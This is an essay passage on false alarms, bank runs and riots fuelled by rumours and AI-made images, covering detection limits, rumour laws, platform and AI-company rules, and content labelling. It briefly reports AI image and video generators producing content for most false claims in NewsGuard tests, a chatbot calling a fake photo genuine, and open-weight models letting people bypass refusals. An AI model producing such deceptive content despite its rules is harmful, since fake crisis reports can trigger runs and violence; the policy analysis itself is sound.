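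Responding to a false report can also be dangerous. Police in Yonkers, New York, who faced the same sort of intruder prank as the Irish police, warned that officers who rush in to arrest a nonexistent intruder could endanger themselves and the family, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025).

Stopping a train to check a bridge does not damage the bridge, but a bank supervisor who closes or publicly inspects a sound bank might start the run they were trying to prevent.

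### When the response confirms the rumour

On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers were queuing outside its branches the next morning. The report was true and the bank was already short of money, so this was not a self-fulfilling report. But news of the support, which was meant to keep the bank going, frightened its depositors. A leaked alert from a monitoring system could also frighten depositors at a bank that needed no help.

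In its draft *Operational Guidance on Banks' Communication* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, expects banks to monitor social media for misinformation, prevent leaks and be able to answer false claims quickly with evidence. It treats even some messages to a bank's own staff as high-risk, because asking staff to follow special secrecy rules could reveal that the bank might be about to fail. Banks have until 30 June 2027 to meet the expectations, according to the agency's *Public consultation on the Operational Guidance on Banks’ Communication* (2025).

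Under the draft, once the authorities have decided that a bank is failing, the bank should also generally make no public statement about their plans for it until the authorities have announced them. Legal duties to inform investors can conflict with this, so banks are supposed to find out in advance which announcements they may delay.

If an authority denies only false rumours, its silence confirms the true ones. After media reports about one bank, the SRB avoided this problem by stating that it never comments on individual banks and "never issues warnings about banks". Such a rule makes silence uninformative, but it also prevents the agency from vouching for a sound bank.

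A public denial can also alarm people who had not heard the rumour. At the bank with 50,000 customers, about 830 saw a false post. If one in ten of them would withdraw their money, the bank faces 83 withdrawals. Emailing a denial to everyone might calm those 83 people but prompt one in 100 of the other 49,170 customers to withdraw. That would cause about 490 withdrawals, so the bank would have done better to reply only to the people who asked. But if half of its customers had already seen the post, silence would lead to 2,500 withdrawals, compared with 250 after a denial.

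Nobody seems to have measured these rates in a real run. The American surveys after Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggest that information about deposit insurance calms people who have just read bad news, but they can't show how many people a denial would alarm. Toyokawa Shinkin's notice inviting worried customers upstairs made its run worse, and the Bulgarian central bank vouched for a bank that ran out of cash three days later. The limited evidence favours a quick denial when many customers have already heard the rumour and the bank can offer proof. When few have heard it, answering customers privately is probably safer.

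Police face the same choice when they deploy officers. Residents who see a row of police vans on a quiet road may reasonably conclude that the police expect a riot. Some will stay at home, but others may come out to watch, and people who want a riot learn where to go. Keeping officers nearby and out of sight reduces this risk, but it also deters fewer people.

When a response prevents a run or a riot, the alarm that prompted it looks false afterwards. A monitoring system's published record can therefore understate its accuracy. The operators of a bad system can also excuse its false alarms by claiming that the response prevented a crisis.

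### Real pictures dismissed as fake

People who have learned to expect fakes may reject real evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and many had filmed the event. In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo suggested that his New Year's address at the end of 2018 was a deepfake. He had been ill, and the soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Forensic tests later found no sign of manipulation.

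The same mistake in a control room could be deadly. Staff who had dealt with nine fake pictures of collapsed bridges might let the trains run when someone sent a picture of a real collapse.

Chatbots are a poor safeguard because they misidentify real images and label fake ones genuine. They attributed genuine photographs of guardsmen in Los Angeles to Afghanistan. After a real attack on a train near Huntingdon, in England, in November 2025, Grok wrote that an AI-made picture of an injured man "appears to be a genuine photo". Google Lens's AI summary described the same picture as a still from a BBC report, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025).

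Specialised detectors are usually better, but they do worse on the fakes people encounter than on the ones researchers use to develop the detectors. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of material that circulated online in 2024, freely available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic experts. Both the detectors and the fakes have changed since, so a control room would need recent figures for pictures like the ones it receives.

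### What a control room can settle in an hour

Some companies add an invisible watermark to pictures that their AI tools make or edit. A camera or an editing program can also attach a signed provenance record, which lists where a file came from and what edits people have made. Either can settle a specific question about a picture's origin or editing within minutes, but many pictures have neither, and copying or uploading a file often removes the record.

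| Check | What it may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-image detector | The picture is probably AI-made | Whether the event happened |
| Invisible watermark | A particular AI tool made or edited the picture | How much it changed; nothing if there is no watermark |
| Signed provenance record | Which device or program produced the file, and when | Whether the caption is true |
| Search for earlier copies | The picture is older than the event | Anything about a new picture |
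| Camera, phone call or visit | Whether the bridge is standing | Who made the fake |

A visible label can disappear just as easily. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Truck Pushing Car From Railway Crossing* (2026) describes a clip that had an AI label when it was first posted but that others later shared as real.

Even a perfect detector of fabricated images would miss a real one with a false caption. After a fatal train crash in Urda, Spain, in October 2026, people shared a video that supposedly showed the passengers' last moments. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Moments Before 2026 Train Crash In Urda, Spain* (2026) reports that the video was posted on Facebook in February 2020.

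A fake picture does not prove that nothing happened. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) found that someone had used Google's AI to make a video of damage to the bridge between Russia and Crimea. That explains where the video came from, but an engineer would still have to inspect the bridge to know its condition.

Suppose a railway receives 100 pictures of damaged bridges, five of them real, and its detector flags 90% of the fakes but also 10% of the real ones. On average, it would flag about 86 fakes and 0.5 real pictures, so a flagged picture would still have about a one in 170 chance of being real. At the costs in the earlier example, this is nearly six times the chance that justifies stopping the trains. The railway should therefore inspect the bridge even when the detector labels the picture a fake, unless a camera or a driver has already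 shown that the bridge is intact.

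## Laws and company rules on false alarms and AI-made content

A railway can check whether a bridge has collapsed without knowing who made a fake picture of the collapse. To prevent more false alarms, lawmakers have tried to change the behaviour of the people who spread false reports, the platforms that carry them and the companies whose AI tools can make them.

### People who spread false reports

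About 20 US states passed laws against false statements about banks after a financial panic in 1907, according to American Banker's *Court Strikes Down Law Designed to Prevent Bank Runs*. No court had interpreted California's 1917 law in a reported case until Summit Bank of Oakland sued a former vice president, Robert Rogers. In 2009 he had allegedly advised the bank's customers on the classifieds website Craigslist to "leave before they close". The bank was still open and profitable three years later.

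In 2012 the California Court of Appeal ruled the law unconstitutional. Under US Supreme Court decisions on criminal libel, prosecutors generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The California law required them to prove only that the speaker made the statement deliberately, so a person who passed on a rumour in good faith could go to jail for a year. The judges also found the law too vague, because people couldn't tell in advance which remarks might "by inference" damage a bank's standing.

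Summit Bank argued that the law was aimed at bank runs, not opinions. The court replied that a run happens because listeners react to what they hear, so a law against causing that reaction restricts the speech itself. The same reasoning would apply to almost any self-fulfilling report. The judges added that people need more freedom to discuss banks during a financial crisis.

The ruling doesn't bind other states. New York's law was still in force in January 2026, with nearly the same wording as California's, according to FindLaw's *False statements or rumors as to banking institutions*. North Carolina's law applies only if the speaker acts "willfully and maliciously", according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Willfully and maliciously making derogatory reports* (2012). The Iowa Legislature's *False statements concerning state banks* (2018) requires malice or an intent to deceive,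 and specifically mentions statements that may cause "a general withdrawal of deposits". Maryland allows up to three years in prison for a wilful untrue statement, according to PocketLaw's *Derogatory statements*. All of these laws can apply even if no bank run follows.

Britain's false communications offence, in section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023, explicitly requires the sender to know the information is false. The sender must also intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it, and have no reasonable excuse for sending it. The maximum sentence in England and Wales is six months in prison, or 51 weeks once another sentencing provision takes effect.

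The harm doesn't have to happen, and the Act doesn't define it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out. The Act also doesn't mention financial loss, so a person who invents a bank failure only to make customers move their savings may not be guilty of this offence. Prosecutors could still argue that he meant to frighten them.

In August 2024 a court jailed a man for three months under section 179 for pretending on a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him through Derby. Police also arrested a woman in Cheshire over a post that gave a false name for the Southport killer, but took no further action because they had too little evidence. Prosecutors can prove that a man knew nobody was chasing him much more easily than they can prove that someone knew a name was wrong. The Free Speech Union counts 23 prosecutions for false communications, compared with hundreds for threatening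 ones.

Nigeria is prosecuting two women over a rumour about a bank. Police allege that around 28 July 2026 the women posted on Facebook and WhatsApp that Access Bank would stop operating on 23 September, and advised customers to close their accounts. THISDAY's *Two Women Arraigned Over Alleged False Access Bank Shutdown Rumour* (2026) reports that both pleaded not guilty. The judge ordered them held in prison until he could hear formal bail applications, and set the case for 25 November. The report doesn't mention anyone withdrawing money.

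The women face charges under two laws. Section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act covers messages that the sender knows are false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 7 million naira (about $4,900), or both, according to Nairametrics' *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria’s Cybercrimes Act* (2025). A charge under Section 59 of the Criminal Code is easier to prove because the section also covers a person who had reason to believe that the report was false.

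A US rule for radio and television stations sets a stricter test. The Federal Communications Commission can punish a station for a hoax about a crime or catastrophe only if the station knew the report was false, could have foreseen substantial public harm, and directly caused such harm.

| Law | What the speaker must know or intend | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| New York bank law | To make the statement; knowledge that it is false is not clearly required | None, if the statement is derogatory to a bank's finances |
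| North Carolina bank law | Malice | None, if the statement is derogatory to a bank's finances |
| Britain, section 179 | That it is false | The sender must intend psychological or physical harm |
| Nigeria, section 24 | That it is false | The sender must aim to cause disorder or threaten life |
| Nigeria, section 59 | That it is false, or have reason to believe so | The report must be likely to cause fear or disturb the peace |
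| US broadcast hoax rule | That it is false | Substantial public harm must really happen |

Most of these laws would not have covered the rumour about Toyokawa Shinkin, which began as teasing and spread among people who seem to have believed it. A law against knowingly spreading false reports can deter a fraudster, but it can't stop people who believe the story from repeating it.

### Platforms in a crisis

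The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services create serious risks, including those to public security, elections and public health, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act does not name bank runs, though a large one might count as a threat to public security. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

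The Act also has a crisis procedure. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can order the largest platforms to assess how they are contributing to a serious threat and to respond. The order can initially last up to three months. This procedure might help during a war or an epidemic, but the board would hardly have had time to meet during the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

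Meta's response to the 2024 British riots suggests that companies can be slow too. In April 2025, its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, published a decision on three posts from the riots. Two contained pictures, probably AI-made, that showed Muslim men as attackers or as people to chase. Meta had left all three posts up. The Board found that Meta did not activate its crisis protocol until 6 August, a week after the attack outside the Southport mosque and a day before the counter-protests that largely ended the disorder.

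The large platforms also have rules on AI-made scenes. In 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to label some AI-made content, such as a real building made to look as if it were on fire or a fictional tornado approaching a real town. It puts a more prominent label on videos about news or finance. TikTok's guidelines that year banned AI-made content that faked a crisis event, even with a label. Meta decided in 2024 to label most AI-made content and remove it only if it broke another rule, such as the one against false claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. That rule could cover an invented mob at a named address, but probably not an invented queue at a bank.

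A US law imposing such rules would face the same obstacle as California's bank law. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that courts now treat a platform's choices about what to show as protected editorial judgment, so laws that dictate those choices are likely to fail. Mei regrets this and wants courts to rethink the doctrine. For now, American platforms' rules on false alarms are mostly voluntary, and a new owner or manager can drop them.

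### What AI companies forbid

AI companies' policies mostly ban deception in general terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit deceit, fraud and impersonation. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits fraud and other misleading activities, though Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary or artistic work. Anthropic's policy covers misleading information about organisations as well as people, which would include a false claim that a bank had failed. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models prohibits using them to create or promote disinformation.

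AI tools can produce content that their makers' policies ban. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16. That December it tested Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro on 30 false claims and got images for all of them. Both companies have released newer models since, so these rates may be out of date. The British researchers who surveyed bank customers apparently had no difficulty getting AI to write false claims about the safety of people's money.

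Companies can't easily write a better filter, because most requests look harmless. An image of "people queuing outside a bank in the rain" could illustrate a school textbook, and the person who turns it into a false report may add the bank's name later in a caption. A tool could more reasonably refuse to put a real bank's name into a fake news bulletin announcing its collapse. That would inconvenience few people, but it would only stop fakes that include the claim in the picture.

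People can avoid even this refusal by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta can forbid disinformation in Llama's licence, but it can't see what someone does with a copy on a private computer. The strongest form of this objection is that a forger doesn't need AI. Chrysidis and colleagues found that misleading posts use real pictures with false captions far more often than AI-made ones. Even if every AI company refused every such request, a forger could use an old photograph of another bank's queue. The Bank of Saga's customers queued after an email with no picture.

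Refusals by AI models may be more useful against large numbers of fake posts than against a single fake picture. An old photograph can't replace hundreds of invented witnesses who each describe the queue in their own words and answer questions about it. An AI company that notices one customer running hundreds of invented people can close the account without judging whether each post is true. Open-weight models weaken this defence too, but running a large network of convincing fake people on them takes more skill and money than making one picture.

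### Marks and labels required by law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers of deepfakes to label them visibly and AI-made content to carry hidden marks that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the hidden marks. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

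A voluntary code describes how companies can comply. Signatories agree to combine digitally signed information about a file's origin with an invisible watermark, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The duty covers text as well as pictures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it will mark Claude's writing.

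The Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and events, so a fake image of a queue outside a real bank counts. But the labelling duty does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager made the picture of the Lancaster bridge for fun, the Act would not have required a visible label, even in an EU country. The AI company would still have had to add the hidden mark.

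Text has a wider exemption. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label only if there was no human review or editorial control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*. Nazir Ali said his staff did most of the work on the listing for the Dublin Halloween parade. If they took responsibility for the text, the same listing might not need a label today and would still draw a crowd.

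China's rules require more of platforms. Since 1 September 2025, AI services there have had to put a visible label on realistic content and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that seems to be AI-made, even if the poster did not declare it. Chinese criminal law also allows up to three years in prison for inventing a disaster or emergency and spreading the story online, or up to seven if the consequences are serious. In 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man they suspected of using ChatGPT to write stories about a train crash that never happened.

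India introduced similar duties on 20 February 2026. AI-made content must have a prominent label and a lasting hidden mark where this is technically possible, and large platforms must ask users whether their uploads are AI-made and check the answers. The government also gave platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. The fuel queues began the next month. Drivers bought fuel so quickly that even removal within three hours might have come too late, and much of what people shared was old photographs, which needed no AI label.

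### What labels change

A label added when someone makes a picture has a big advantage over a correction because people can see it from the start. In Slaughter and colleagues' study, most of the reposts came before the volunteers' note. But the label only helps if it survives copying and people respond to it.

In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. A bank that used AI to write a truthful denial could therefore lose some credibility by labelling it.

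In other experiments, people who knew that something was AI-made were still influenced by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved people's opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. This is reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) found that some participants continued to rely on a deepfake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing after a warning that it was fake, including some who believed the warning.

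Labeling some fakes can make the unlabeled ones more convincing. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than when no headlines carried them. If most AI tools mark their output, an unmarked fake from an open-weight model may seem more credible for the same reason, as may an old photograph with a new caption.

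These studies measured beliefs, opinions and willingness to share, not withdrawals or trips to a petrol station. Even a large change in belief may not stop a depositor with a lot to lose from withdrawing her money. The customer from the first section has $100,000 at risk, and her trip to the bank costs $50. If a video convinces her that the bank has a 2% chance of failing and a label lowers her estimate to 1%, waiting still costs her $1,000 on average, 20 times as much as the trip. The label would have to bring her estimate below 0.05% to keep her at home.

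A visible label on AI-made content could do more to prevent a panic if everyone knows that everyone else has seen it, because each person would then expect fewer others to run. Hidden marks can't have this effect unless a platform turns them into visible labels. They are mainly useful to fact-checkers and control rooms, as with the fake picture of a rally in Wigan.

### Slower sharing and emergency limits

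Limits on sharing apply to true and false messages alike, so nobody has to judge which are false. They also target the right thing if Cookson and colleagues are correct that wide retweeting, not negative tone, increases the risk of a bank run. Since January 2019, WhatsApp has let users worldwide forward a message to no more than five chats at once. In April 2020 it cut this to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and reported a 70% fall in such messages.

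However, the messages about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp in May 2019, four months after WhatsApp extended its five-chat forwarding limit worldwide. Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues found in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) that, in simulations based on public groups, such limits could greatly delay a message but could not stop a very popular one. A delay helps a bank that can phone its largest customers in the meantime, but it helps less if those customers are already phoning each other. The limits also delay the bank's denial.

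Governments sometimes block social media or the whole internet during unrest. The best evidence that this reduces violence comes from Germany, where attacks on refugees fell during Facebook and internet outages. But Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) found that deliberate shutdowns in India were associated with more violent protest, perhaps because peaceful marches need more coordination than riots. Governments tend to shut down the internet where they expect violence, though, so it is hard to tell whether the shutdowns caused it.

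A shutdown would be a particularly bad response to a run on a bank. Customers who suddenly can't reach their accounts or read the central bank's statement have a new reason to think the rumour is true.

### True reports that officials call false

The most serious objection to rumour laws is that governments use them against people who tell the truth. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded an eye doctor, Li Wenliang, for making "untrue comments" after he warned colleagues about a new illness like SARS. The illness was Covid-19, and he died of it the next month. Bulgarian courts could have jailed people for an accurate warning about Corporate Commercial Bank in June 2014 if they had relied on the central bank to decide what was true.

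Defenders of such laws can reply that a well-written one requires proof that the speaker knew the report was false. Nigeria added this requirement in February 2024, when it narrowed section 24 of its Cybercrimes Act to cover only pornography and knowingly false messages meant to cause disorder or threaten life. That September, prosecutors used the narrower law against four journalists who had reported allegations of fraud involving the head of another bank, Guaranty Trust, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). CPJ's *3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations, despite reform* (2025) reports that the four spent almost six months in jail before an out-of-court settlement freed them.

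CPJ counted at least 25 journalists prosecuted under the Act before the reform and five in about 20 months after it. The Act dates from 2015, so the yearly rate barely changed. Requiring proof that the accused knew a statement was false protects people at trial, but police can arrest someone and a judge can refuse bail long before trial. The women accused of spreading the Access Bank rumour also went to prison before any court had decided whether they lied. A law that allowed only fines, or that required real harm as the US broadcast rule does, would be harder to abuse.

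Telangana Today published a call for a national policy in India that would let the government and platforms coordinate in real time against viral rumours about essential goods. Hyderabad's police commissioner had said the city had enough fuel for 60 days, but panic buying was emptying some stations. Under such a policy, officials might ask platforms to remove a post saying that a station had run out, even though the post was true and useful to drivers. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier rule, challenged by the comedian Kunal Kamra, that would have let a government unit identify false news about the government's own business.

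Satirists have reason to worry about labels too. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advert, sued. The law required a label in text so large that it would have filled his whole screen. Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* explains that the US Supreme Court protects even deliberate lies unless they cause another legally recognised harm.

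Film-makers need scenes of burning cities, and fact-checkers need to show the fakes they are exposing. Banks need convincing false posts for practice, and *One Year Later* (Bickenbach, Carr and Spitler, 2024) recommends unannounced crisis drills. An AI tool that refused to make any alarming scene would hinder all of this work, while a forger would switch to another tool.

Exemptions can deal with most of these cases. The EU lets artists and satirists disclose AI use in a way that doesn't spoil the work, and under the US broadcast rule, a clearly announced drama is presumed to do no harm. But these exemptions protect only the original. Someone can cut the disclaimer off a bank's drill video and post the rest as news, so the bank would be wise to put the word "exercise" across every frame.

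### Making the report matter less

Rules on content will always miss some false reports. Eric Spitler, who worked for the FDIC before teaching law, thinks governments couldn't stop online falsehoods from threatening banks even if they had the political will to try. According to *Bank Runs and Social Media*, his *Yelling "Fire" in the Financial Theater* (2024) argues instead for stronger banks and better deposit insurance. The evidence on failing banks supports him, since strong banks usually survived runs, whatever had started them.

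Deposit insurance would do far more than a label on AI-made content to stop a customer with $100,000 from rushing to withdraw it. But covering every large business account would be expensive, so some customers will remain uninsured. To reassure them, the bank can arrange credit with the central bank in advance and show proof that it can pay. This approach also works against true reports that exaggerate a small problem, such as the 2021 report about BP's petrol stations, which a law against false reports would not have covered.

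Petrol stations can limit how much each driver buys, and governments can publish how much fuel is in each depot. Both measures help whether the shortage is real or imaginary, though announcing a limit too early may make drivers think fuel is running out.

Riots have no equivalent of deposit insurance, though prompt, accurate information may come closest. In August 2025, British police chiefs advised forces to consider publishing the nationality and ethnicity of people charged in high-profile cases. This would not have prevented the attack outside the Southport mosque, which happened before prosecutors had charged anyone. Police could have released more information immediately, but a wrong or incomplete official statement might have caused its own trouble and damaged the trial. While police confirm the facts, they can still protect the places that a false report has made into targets.
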